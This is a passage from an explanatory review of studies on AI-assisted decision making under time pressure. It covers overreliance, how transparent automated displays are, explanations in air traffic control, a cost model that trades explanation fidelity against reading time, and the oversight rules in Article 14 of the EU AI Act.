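In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) adapted the alien-medicine puzzles of Lage and colleagues. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules, and participants picked one medicine. The best medicine scored 1, a correct medicine that treated fewer symptoms scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0. The researchers set the machine to recommend the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, so its average score was 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70.

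The explanation named one intermediate symptom. In one puzzle, the machine recommended tranquillisers because the alien had low blood pressure. Low blood pressure wasn't among the listed symptoms, but under one rule brain fog causes it, and under another, low blood pressure with migraine, thirst and bloating calls for tranquillisers. Participants could check the explanation against the rules on the screen. The explanation was a step in the puzzle's own logic, so the study didn't test a surrogate model.

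Participants under time pressure saw two timers. One counted down the whole session. The other allowed 60 seconds per alien, turned orange with ten seconds left and red at zero, and then counted into negative numbers. Nothing happened when the 60 seconds ran out, so people felt hurried but could still finish. One group saw the advice and explanation along with the puzzle. A second group had to answer first and could then revise. A third group got a random mix of puzzles in these two formats and puzzles without advice, and a fourth group never got advice.

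In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute sessions, with timers on in every other session. When the advice came first, overreliance, the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people followed, was 51% without timers and 56% with them. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). But people who had worked with timers kept up their pace after the timers were gone, which made the two conditions harder to compare. In the second experiment, each of 316 people therefore worked for 20 minutes either with timers throughout or without any.

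| Advice | Score: no timers | Score: timers | Seconds: no timers | Seconds: timers | Overreliance: no timers | Overreliance: timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Answer first, then advice | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Random mix | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

This time, overreliance (following bad recommendations) rose from 41% to 59% with advice first, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.008). Advice first also became the fastest format, although without timers the three formats with advice had taken about equally long. Accuracy remained similar across those three formats.

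The machine's advice also helped more under time pressure. Compared with no advice, seeing it first raised the average score by 0.11 without timers and by 0.23 with them, because unaided people did so much worse when hurried. That is a good reason to give hurried people advice, but it doesn't show that the explanations helped, since everyone who saw the advice also saw an explanation. Half of the machine's poor recommendations still earned half a point, so the scoring was more forgiving than supervising a system that can make dangerous braking decisions.

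Overreliance was partly a personal habit, since people who overrelied in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten. Swaroop and colleagues split the participants in half by how much they overrelied. The half that overrelied less scored higher than both unaided people and the machine alone, while the other half did not beat both. This is partly true by definition, because following bad advice lowers the score, but the pattern largely held when the researchers sorted people by their first ten minutes and scored them on the rest. With timers on, the half that overrelied more scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The analysis was exploratory, so a new experiment is needed to confirm these results.

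### When in the decision the pressure falls

Time pressure can also make people rely on a machine less. Swaroop and colleagues describe an earlier study by Cao and colleagues in which people gave their own answer, saw the machine's, and could then revise. Giving people less time to look at the case before their first answer did not consistently increase their reliance on the machine. Giving them less time to revise usually reduced it, probably because people with no time to reconsider keep their first answer. The effects depended on the type of task.

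A supervisor of a driverless car is closer to the people who saw the advice first, because the car has already braked when the supervisor looks at the screen. Doing nothing lets that decision stand, so a supervisor who runs out of time accepts the machine's decision, whereas people who ran out of time in Cao and colleagues' study kept their own.

Experts under a strict deadline also moved towards the machine, but not by much. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The participants first did this alone. After a two-week break, they did it again with a neural network's estimate on the screen. For half the images in each round they worked against a ten-second countdown, and the interface limited what they could do once it expired.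 The researchers measured reliance as

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

where "first" is the expert's unaided estimate and "final" is the one made with the machine's help. If an expert first said 40%, the machine said 60% and the expert then settled on 50%, reliance would be 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. The average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017).

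This measure is flawed because it ignores the direction of the change. If the machine's estimate was 60%, an expert who moved from 40% to 30%, away from the advice, would still score 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25. Hurried estimates probably vary more, so some of the rise could be noise. But a regression that accounts for direction gave a similar result. Under the countdown, the weight of the machine's estimate in the final answer rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight of the expert's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

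Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often experts abandoned a correct judgment to follow the machine's wrong one. They called an estimate correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumour cells, a threshold for one kind of DNA test. They found 38 such switches in 560 cases, about 7%. Half of the switches happened under the countdown, so time pressure didn't make them more common. The final estimates in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under the countdown and 19.4 without it. With 19 cases in each group and errors that varied widely, that difference is only suggestive.

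On the whole, the network helped. Under the countdown, the experts' average error was 15.3 percentage points alone and 12.2 with the network. Without the countdown, it was 13.6 alone and 11.7 with the network. The display explained the estimate with example images and with marks on the cells the network had detected. The network's percentage was calculated directly from those detections, so the marks were part of the calculation and not a surrogate for it. Everyone who saw the estimate also saw the explanations, so here too the separate effect of the explanations is unknown.

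Other research on deadlines is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people depended more on automation when time was short and another in which they depended on it less.

### Choosing between uncrewed vehicles

Researchers who study operators in cockpits and control rooms use the term *automation transparency* for how much of a machine's reasoning, aims and expected results its display shows. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments on it, more than half of them military. More transparency tended to improve people's grasp of the situation and their performance without adding to their mental workload, at least when they were responding to a machine's proposals or supervising it. Whether these benefits appeared, and how large they were, varied with the task and with how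 designers fitted the information into the main display.

Some of the best evidence comes from a group at the University of Western Australia. In its experiments, students choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it. Lower scores are better, and each mission weights the three scores differently. Conditions along the route, such as rain, raise or lower the scores. An automated aid recommends one vehicle.

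The basic display shows students how much weight the aid gave each score. The detailed display adds bar charts of the scores the aid calculated for both vehicles. Each bar has a symbol above it for every condition the aid included, with the amount that condition added or subtracted. If the aid left out the rain, the rain symbol appears on the map but not on the chart. The charts show the aid's own calculation, including any mistakes, so they aren't a surrogate and have no fidelity gap.

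Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 students 200 missions each, with at most 25 seconds per mission. The aid was right on three missions out of four. With the detailed display, students accepted good advice 91% of the time instead of 86%, and made correct decisions in 10.7 seconds instead of 11.7. They also found the work less demanding. But they rejected bad advice only 73% of the time, against 72% with the basic display. Overall accuracy can be worked out from these figures:

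basic display: 0.75 × 0.86 + 0.25 × 0.72 = 82.5%

detailed display: 0.75 × 0.91 + 0.25 × 0.73 = 86.5%

The students beat the aid's 75% accuracy with either display, which people in many advice studies fail to do. Gaining four points in accuracy while deciding a second faster is a good result, and it shows that more information need not slow an operator down. But nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from missions on which the aid was right. A supervisor whom the system calls in only for suspicious braking would mostly face decisions on which the aid is wrong, where the improvement was one percentage point and could have been chance.

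About half the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew meant 90% or 60%. The labels had no overall benefit. Students rejected bad advice 74% of the time when the aid was somewhat confident and 64% when it was highly confident. They also accepted more good advice when it was highly confident, so the label mainly changed how readily they agreed.

In two later experiments, however, reported in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), the detailed display did not significantly improve students' overall ability to tell good advice from bad. The researchers then pooled all six of the group's experiments on this task and found that the detailed display made people faster and more accurate and lowered their workload. It also made them more inclined to agree with the aid, and it did not improve their rejection of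 bad advice.

In the 2025 experiments, students could also open the detailed display when they wanted it. It appeared without delay or clutter, but they opened it on only about 41% of missions, and 33 of the 161 students never opened it. They tended to open it on missions they thought were hard. They were no more accurate with this choice than with either display shown all the time.

### Twelve seconds instead of twenty-five

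In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft used the same kind of vehicle task and gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds per decision. Under the shorter limit, people used the aid less accurately and felt more overloaded. With more transparency, they were more accurate, trusted the aid more and found it easier to use, but transparency did not reduce the harm done by the shorter limit.

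The finding suggests that a good explanation doesn't reduce the accuracy people lose under time pressure, but showing one may still help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shorter time limit lowers accuracy from 82% to 76% with a basic display and from 86% to 80% with a detailed one. People lose six points with either display, but the detailed one is four points better at both limits.

The 12-second limit was demanding. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, students who had more than twice as long took about 11 seconds on average to reach a correct decision, so a 12-second limit would have cut many of those decisions short. Twelve seconds is still more than four times the average take-over time of the drivers in Zhang and colleagues' review. The display in this study again showed more of the aid's workings, and the researchers don't describe it as a surrogate.

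### Recommendations and added information

In these experiments, the additional information always came with a recommendation. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, ran the vehicle task with and without recommendations to find out what the information and the recommendation each contribute. The 142 students had up to 60 seconds per mission. One group saw only the map and the basic data. A second group also saw bar charts with the system's final scores for each vehicle. A third saw the same charts with the conditions and amounts behind each score. The charts showed the system's own figures, so this experiment did not test a surrogate either.

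Recommendations raised accuracy from 85% to 89% and saved about 1.3 seconds per correct decision. The added information had no significant effect on accuracy overall. It raised accuracy to 91% when students also had a recommendation, but made no significant difference when they didn't. A direct test found no clear evidence that the benefit differed between the two situations (p = 0.28), so it would be premature to conclude that added information helps only alongside a recommendation.

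The decision times are more surprising, because seeing the full calculation slowed students much less than seeing only the final scores. Students took 14.2 seconds to reach a correct decision without added information, 15.7 with the full calculation and 19.9 with only the final scores. Gegoff and colleagues credit the simple graphic symbols in the fuller display. Another likely reason is that students could compare the full calculation with the map item by item, whereas checking a bare score meant redoing the sum.

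Part of the extra time may come from the experiment itself. After each mission, the two groups with added information had to say whether it had been accurate, which gave them a reason to check it that the first group lacked. They were right on 93% of missions with a recommendation and 94% without one. The difference was statistically significant, and it fits the idea that people look a little more carefully when they haven't been given an answer.

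The high scores matter more than the gap between them. About a third of the missions contained an error in the information, so a student who always answered "accurate" would have scored only about two-thirds. Students can evidently find the errors when they have up to a minute and know they will be asked whether the information is accurate. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, with at most 25 seconds and no such question, students accepted more than a quarter of the bad advice, even with the detailed display. It is therefore unlikely that they accepted it only because they couldn't read the chart, and some probably didn't look closely enough.

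### Several tasks at once

An operator can also be short of time because they have too many other tasks. In *The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance*, Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs (2025) had 30 people run a simulated drone operation with several tasks, one of which an AI system helped with. As the workload rose, people did worse on that task and relied more on the system, especially when the task had low priority.

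Leaving the alerts to the system was sensible in one respect, because it freed people for their other work. But they also verified fewer alerts, even though many were false. Their use of the system's explanations depended on the priority of the task, and workload had no significant effect on it. These explanations gave only basic perceptual information, whereas a surrogate's explanation describes what drove a decision. The result suggests that a supervisor watching many vehicles would look at an explanation if the vehicle seemed important, and might otherwise accept the braking without checking it.

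### Air traffic control

Experienced air traffic controllers have been much less enthusiastic about explanations than the students in the vehicle experiments. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested three displays with 11 experienced controllers and 10 students about to finish their training. An algorithm proposed new routes for aircraft that were on course to come too close to each other. It generated many sets of routes, kept mostly the best ones, and altered and recombined them.

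The simplest display showed only the proposed routes and the instructions to give the pilots. A second added a heat map, with green areas where an aircraft could safely turn and red areas where it would come too close to another. A third, the storyboard, explained the solution step by step. It also showed a less efficient alternative and what to do if the controller acted late. The heat map plotted routes the algorithm had tried, so it showed the search itself rather than a surrogate's approximation of it.

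All 11 experienced controllers preferred the plain display. They said it was clearer and let them decide faster. Some worried that the heat map would cover important information on the radar screen, or that they couldn't recover quickly from a solution they hadn't devised themselves. Students were more open to the alternatives, though six of the ten still chose the plain display for future use. Many participants thought the fuller displays would be more useful for training or planning.

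These are informed opinions about speed rather than measurements. Each display stayed up for 30 to 60 seconds and participants drew their own solution afterwards, so nobody had to act on an explanation within a few seconds. The plain display also resembled tools the controllers already knew, while the other two were new to them.

In a later paper, *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. They compared the heat map with the plain display, using scalp electrodes to estimate mental workload. Estimated workload was lower with the heat map for both experienced controllers and students, though the effect was small. Participants also said they were more willing to use the heat map.

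The two papers appear to report on the same trial, so they don't look like independent evidence. Both describe 11 experienced controllers and 10 students of the same ages, at the same school, with the same algorithm and displays. Participants were asked whether they would like to use the tool in future and whether they liked the interface. Hurter and colleagues found the plain display significantly more acceptable on these two questions, while Cartocci and colleagues found the opposite. The trial therefore can't settle which display controllers would accept. The lower workload reading comes from 21 people who weren't hurried, and it doesn't show that they decided better or faster.

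Air traffic controllers may want explanations mainly for purposes other than making the decision. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries for *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, asking about an imagined system that proposes ways to keep aircraft apart. All eight wanted explanations for writing reports, and seven wanted them to justify a decision to a supervisor. They were less likely to want one when the advice matched their own assessment. Much of this demand arises after the decision, when controllers have more time to read.

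Fennedy and colleagues also describe two earlier European projects. In one, called MAHALO, controllers' responses depended on how well the advice fitted their own way of solving conflicts, but not on the amount of transparency. The other tested a surrogate by showing controllers predictions of take-off delays explained by LIME, by SHAP and by DALEX, another explanation tool. Red bars marked factors that increased the predicted delay and green bars marked those that reduced it. The controllers preferred DALEX, but criticised all three because they couldn't see why the chosen factors mattered for their work. This is the closest these air traffic studies come to testing LIME on operators, but it gathered opinions of the charts, which can't show whether a LIME list would improve a decision made in a hurry.

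### Why the results differ

Differences in what was on the screen help explain why the vehicle studies were favourable and the controllers were sceptical. The vehicle displays showed the aid's actual arithmetic, in a form that designers had worked out with defence specialists, whereas a LIME list is an estimate of how the model behaves, with errors of its own. A student who sees that rain is missing from the chart can tell that the aid has made a mistake, but a supervisor who sees an odd weight in a LIME list has no time to find out whether the fault lies with the model or the explanation.

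Computing a surrogate also takes up some of the time available. LIME took an average of 4.4 seconds per image in Lindl and colleagues' tests, more than a third of a 12-second limit. The vehicle charts appeared as soon as the mission began or, in some experiments, after a short briefing, so the vehicle results are probably close to the best a surrogate could achieve under similar deadlines. A real surrogate might do considerably worse.

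Practice also matters. In the second of the 2025 vehicle experiments, the detailed display had no measurable advantage over the basic one for students who used it in their first 50 missions. For those who used it in their last 50, after 100 other missions, it led to faster and more accurate decisions. Each comparison involved only part of the sample, and according to Tatasciore and colleagues, even the last group was still improving. The controllers had only brief training with the heat map, after an average of 15 years' experience with other displays. Their dislike of it might have faded with practice, though nobody tested that.

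LIME's lists may be harder to get used to than either display. The vehicle charts always showed the same three scores in the same places, so students could learn where to look. A LIME list can name different factors for each decision, and sometimes for the same decision if LIME is run twice. A supervisor who sees a false braking alarm only occasionally will also get much less practice than a student who completes 150 missions in an afternoon.

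The explanations also differ in whether the reader can check them at a glance. The puzzle explanations pointed to a symptom that participants could trace through the rules, and the pathologists could compare the marked cells with the image underneath. If a LIME list names a "dark band across the lane", the supervisor can look at the camera image to see whether there is a dark band and whether it is a shadow. But the image doesn't show whether the band made the model brake, which is what the surrogate estimates.

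People may not check an aid's advice even when checking is easy. The vehicle charts clearly showed the aid's mistakes, but students still missed many of them. People in Spillner and colleagues' study had no deadline, yet they typically spent about six seconds on a final decision and hurried most when they already agreed with the machine. A deadline gives operators another reason to agree, because agreeing is the quickest way to finish.

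"Short of time" also covers very different situations. The pathologists had ten seconds, the vehicle operators had 12 to 60 seconds, and the puzzle solvers had a timer they could ignore. An air traffic controller handling aircraft at cruising height may have minutes before two of them come too close, while Cartocci and colleagues note that a controller in an airport tower has to step in at once. None of these experiments tested an explanation in the two or three seconds that a driver typically takes to respond. The evidence that a good display can make people faster and more accurate comes from people who had practised with the display and took ten seconds or more to decide.

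## How should fidelity be weighed against reading time?

An explanation is worth showing if the errors it helps an operator catch would have cost more than the time spent reading it and the correct decisions it leads the operator to undo. As a formula,

net value = p × r × L − t × c − (1 − p) × w × M

Here p is the chance that the machine is wrong, r is the chance that the explanation reveals the error to an operator who would otherwise have missed it, and L is the loss avoided. Reading takes t seconds, and each second of delay adds a loss of c. In the last term, w is the chance that the explanation leads the operator to override a correct decision, and M is the resulting loss. Even a faithful explanation has no value if the software can't compute it, or the operator can't read it, before the decision is due.

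### A worked example

Suppose the machine is wrong 10% of the time, an uncaught error costs 100, and explanations never cause wrongful overrides. These numbers are invented. The last three columns give the net value at different costs per second of delay.

| Factors shown | Errors revealed | Reading time | Delay costs 0.2 | Delay costs 1 | Delay costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2 s | 2.6 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
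| 2 | 45% | 4 s | 3.7 | 0.5 | −3.5 |
| 6 | 55% | 12 s | 3.1 | −6.5 | −18.5 |

For example, at 0.2 per second, showing two factors is worth 0.10 × 0.45 × 100 − 4 × 0.2 = 3.7, the highest value in that column. At 1 per second, showing one factor is best, and at 2 per second no explanation is worth showing.

A designer needs only a rough estimate of the loss from each second of delay. Going from one factor to two gains 1.5 and adds two seconds of reading, so it is worthwhile if each second loses less than 0.75. Going from two to six gains only 1.0 and adds eight seconds, so it is worthwhile only if each second loses less than 0.125. If each second loses more than 1.5, showing even a single factor loses more than it gains. Delay matters so much here because the operator spends the reading time on every decision, while only one decision in ten is wrong.

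Computing time counts too if the operator has to wait for the explanation. LIME needed 4.4 seconds per image in Lindl and colleagues' tests. At the lowest delay penalty, that wait would subtract 0.9, and a list of two factors would still be worth 2.8. At a penalty of 1 per second, the wait would subtract 4.4, far more than any of the lists is worth.

Wrongful overrides can reverse the ranking. Suppose each one also causes a loss of 100, and short lists lead to more of them because they leave out facts that justified the decision. If operators override 4% of correct decisions when shown one factor, 2% when shown two and 1% when shown six, the average losses per decision are 3.6, 1.8 and 0.9. With reading time counted as a loss of 0.2 per second, the values become −1.0, 1.9 and 2.2, so the longest list is best and the shortest is worse than no list. Because the machine is right nine times as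 often as it is wrong, overriding one more percentage point of its correct decisions cancels out the benefit of revealing nine more percentage points of its errors.

### How many seconds is fidelity worth?

Fidelity affects the result mainly through r. An explanation helps catch an error only if the surrogate captures the real cause, the list includes that cause, and the operator recognises it as a mistake and acts. For the two-factor list, these chances might be 80%, 75% and 75%, which multiply to 45%.

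If a better surrogate picks up the real cause 90% of the time, r rises to about 51% and the explanation's value increases by 0.56. That gain justifies 2.8 extra seconds if each second reduces the value by 0.2, but only about half a second if each second reduces it by 1. The more realistic perturbations that revealed the band-aid in Lindl and colleagues' photograph added about eight seconds of computing, which would reduce the value by 1.6 at the lower rate. Even a surrogate that always found the cause would add only 1.1, which is too little to justify that wait.

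The usual fidelity scores can't replace r in this calculation because they don't measure the share of errors a supervisor would catch. In the worked braking decision, one factor explained 65% of the variance and two explained 93%, but a supervisor shown those factors wouldn't necessarily catch 65% or 93% of the errors. Burger's surrogates often had nearly the same fidelity but named different top factors, and only some of those factors might help a supervisor recognise a false alarm.

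### Deciding what to show in Mission Control

Researchers worked out a similar calculation for spaceflight long before LIME. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 2013), which dates from 1995, describes software for the NASA engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's engines. If a fault appeared while an engine was firing, letting the engine run could destroy the shuttle, but shutting it down too early could force the crew to ditch in the ocean. The engineers had to decide quickly from a screen crowded with numbers.

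Horvitz and Barry define the net value of showing extra data e to someone who already has data E as

(expected utility of the action chosen with E and e, after the time needed to read both) − (expected utility of the action chosen with E alone, after the time needed to read E)

Expected utility is the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The computer calculates both terms from all its data, including data the engineer hasn't seen. If the extra data wouldn't change the action, reading it wastes time.

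This version also allows the harm from delay to change from one second to the next. Horvitz and Barry had an expert estimate how the chance of an explosion grew as a faulty engine kept firing. For the supervisor of a braking car, a second's delay might do very little harm while the lorry is far behind but a great deal once it is close.

They left measuring the burden of reading to future research in psychology, but suggested avoiding the need for that measurement by showing the smallest set of data that leads to the same action as the full set. This requires a model that can already identify the best action. A braking system that brakes for a shadow does not have such a model.

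### When people think checking is worth the effort

The formula assumes that operators read what is on the screen. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people roughly weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. In five experiments, a total of 731 participants had to find the true exit of a maze among four possible ones. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

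The highlighted path had no clear effect on overreliance in small and medium mazes. It reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, presumably because following a highlighted path is much easier than solving a maze that size. A written list of moves ("left, up, right") did no better than no explanation. Overreliance also fell when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

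The explanation that was easiest to see turned the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. The group was small, but people evidently reject a machine's mistake when they can see it at a glance.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also measured how much participants valued explanations. People chose between earning 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer for one that also had an explanation. The software adjusted the lower offer after each choice to find where the two seemed equally attractive. In medium mazes, people gave up about 19 more credits (roughly two cents) per maze for a highlighted path than for a written one.

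These weights reflect how much an explanation is worth to its reader. Other road users bear most of the loss from a wrong braking decision, so a supervisor who weighs only their own effort and reward may read less than the formula recommends. Paying supervisors for each error they catch might help, but it could also encourage them to override correct decisions.

The mazes were much easier to check than most LIME lists. A reader can see that a suggested path is wrong if it goes through a wall, but can't tell from "dark band 0.60" whether the car braked wrongly. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations were perfect, that the stakes were low, and that explanations such as SHAP's don't necessarily show whether a prediction is right.

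### Which quantities have researchers measured?

The 2024 vehicle experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues measured nearly everything the formula needs except the costs. The aid was wrong on 25% of missions. The detailed display raised the rejection of bad advice by one percentage point and reduced wrongful overrides by five. If both kinds of mistake cost 100, the gain is

0.25 × 0.01 × 100 + 0.75 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.25 + 3.75 = 4.0

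Students also decided faster with the display, so t was negative, though the display was not a surrogate. Nearly all of the 4.0 comes from fewer wrongful overrides, which the first version of the worked example left out.

Reading times depend on how researchers measure them. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors took 5.9 seconds per decision and crowd workers 6.9 when they saw only the AI's label. Highlighted text and written reasons each added time, but showing both added less than the sum of the two separate delays. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports a median of 21.4 seconds per page without added explanations and 22.7 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second sample of 63 people, explanations raised the median by 80% to 158%, depending on the scenario. The timer also ran while participants entered ratings, so neither result measures reading time alone.

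The biggest gap in the evidence is the value of r for a LIME list that an operator reads in a few seconds. In Bansal and colleagues' study of beer reviews, people had no such deadline, and LIME's highlights made them less accurate when the machine was wrong, which makes r negative. The harm from delay is also uncertain. A company could estimate it from traffic speeds and crash data, but would need separate figures for different roads.

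Guo and colleagues propose estimating how much any explanation could improve a decision before testing one on people. Their example is a doctor using chest X-rays to decide whether to order a biopsy. Making full use of the available information would raise the average outcome score by about 0.12, or a quarter, compared with making the same choice for every patient. On their own, LIME and SHAP explanations carried less useful information than similar earlier cases did, though Guo and colleagues caution that the ranking may differ in practice. Their measure doesn't include time, so an explanation that scores well could still arrive too late to help.

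They then recommend measuring what happens when people see the explanation. The results may be disappointing, because they cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies in which explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

### What a short list can leave out

Shortening a list of factors saves time on every decision, but may remove the one factor that would have revealed an error. In some of Telnoff and colleagues' scanned documents, the identification code ranked so low that even a six-factor list would have left it out.

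The formula can hide this problem if it assigns the same loss to every error. In the invented example, six factors reveal 10% more of the errors than two do. If each of those extra errors carries a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the six-factor list is worth 2.5 even with reading time valued at 1 per second, compared with 1.0 for the one-factor list. A designer who relies on an average loss could therefore remove the factor that would have prevented the worst accidents.

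Developers can estimate part of r before anyone uses the system. They could collect known errors, confirm the cause of each by editing it out of the input, and record where that cause ranks on LIME's list. The share of errors whose cause ranks first is the largest share that a one-factor list could reveal by naming the cause. For a three-factor list, they would count the errors whose cause ranks in the top three. This test wouldn't show whether operators recognise the cause as a mistake, and it covers only errors the developers already know about.

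Keeping the factors with the largest weights may also be a mistake. A supervisor can already see that the road is wet, so listing that factor adds little. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) describes a way to measure how much a machine's information adds to what people already use. Showing an explanation based on this measure alongside a SHAP explanation improved joint performance more than showing the SHAP explanation alone. A short list could similarly favour factors that operators tend to overlook, but developers would first need data on how operators decide without it.

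### Ways to save time

One compromise is to show a short explanation first and more detail on request. Horvitz and Barry's shuttle display did this by expanding a compact summary of an engine's data while keeping everything in its usual place on the screen. Venditti, Minaskan Karabid and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea in *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for designing explanation interfaces in operational contexts* to a system that suggests the order in which aircraft should use a runway. Controllers see text explanations of each change and can ask for more detail.

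Detail on request helps only if operators open it in the right cases. In the invented example, when each second of reading subtracts 1, going from one factor to six takes ten more seconds, so opening the longer list for a tenth of decisions subtracts an average of 1.0 per decision. The longer list could add at most 2.5 per decision, so to break even, that tenth would have to include at least 40% of the extra errors the list can reveal. Students in the 2025 vehicle experiments left the extra detail closed more than half the time, and a supervisor has little reason to open it if the first factor already seems to justify the braking.

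*Learning how the model behaves before the shift* avoids most of the delay. A supervisor who has studied twenty cases in which the model braked for bridge shadows can recognise another with a glance at the camera. The students in Hase and Bansal's study got better at predicting the outputs of a tabular-data model in this way. Developers could use submodular pick to choose the cases. Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, similarly argues that experts need training and continuing contact with developers before explanations can be effective. Preparation works best for faults that recur, and supervisors will need new examples whenever the model changes.

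Another way to save time is to explain only doubtful decisions. Suppose the 20% of decisions with the lowest confidence contain half the errors, so the machine is wrong on 25% of those decisions. With reading time counted at 1 per second, a two-factor list is worth 7.25 per explained decision, or 1.45 averaged over all decisions. That is more than the 1.0 from showing one factor every time, but the decisions containing the other half of the errors get no explanation.

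Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested a related idea by giving people more time when the AI had low confidence. When people were also shown information about that confidence, the extra time helped them move away from low-confidence advice that was wrong. Overall performance was about the same as with other ways of dividing the time, so people may have done worse on other decisions. This approach has a further problem with surrogates, because it would use them most where the model is nearly undecided, and Burger found that they fitted poorly there.

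People may rely more on an AI's help when they see it less often. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier research that found this effect. They saw the same effect in their own untimed puzzles, but found no significant effect under time pressure.

A more ambitious version adjusts the amount of explanation to the operator's current mental load. In simulations in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* (2026), this worked better than always showing the most or the least explanation. The simulations rest on a theory of how information tires people, and real operators might not behave as it predicts.

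The software can also replace the list with the message "no reliable explanation" when the surrogate fits badly. The message takes almost no time to read and would prevent some wrongful overrides, but supervisors might take its absence as proof that the list is right.

Finally, the machine could slow down or stop to give the operator more time. If each second of delay subtracts 2 from a list's value, none of the three lists is worth showing. If slowing the vehicle reduced that penalty to 0.2 per second, the two-factor list would be worth 3.7, so slowing down would be worthwhile if the penalty for doing so were less than 3.7. But slowing down is dangerous on a fast road with a lorry behind, and stopping the shuttle's engine early could be just as dangerous. Designers therefore need to establish in advance which actions are safe while the operator reads.

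### What EU law requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and override it or bring it to a halt in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate". The article doesn't require an explanation of every decision or set a minimum fidelity or reading time.

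The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

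Article 14 won't apply directly to the braking system, because the Act leaves road vehicles to their own safety legislation. The 2026 amendment made a similar arrangement for machinery.

For systems that the article does cover, companies still lack detailed technical guidance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which concerns quality management. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, notes that the duty to make people aware of automation bias is difficult to enforce. It also argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects how a system's design and context of use can cause overreliance. That context includes the supervisor's time limit, which awareness of automation bias doesn't extend.
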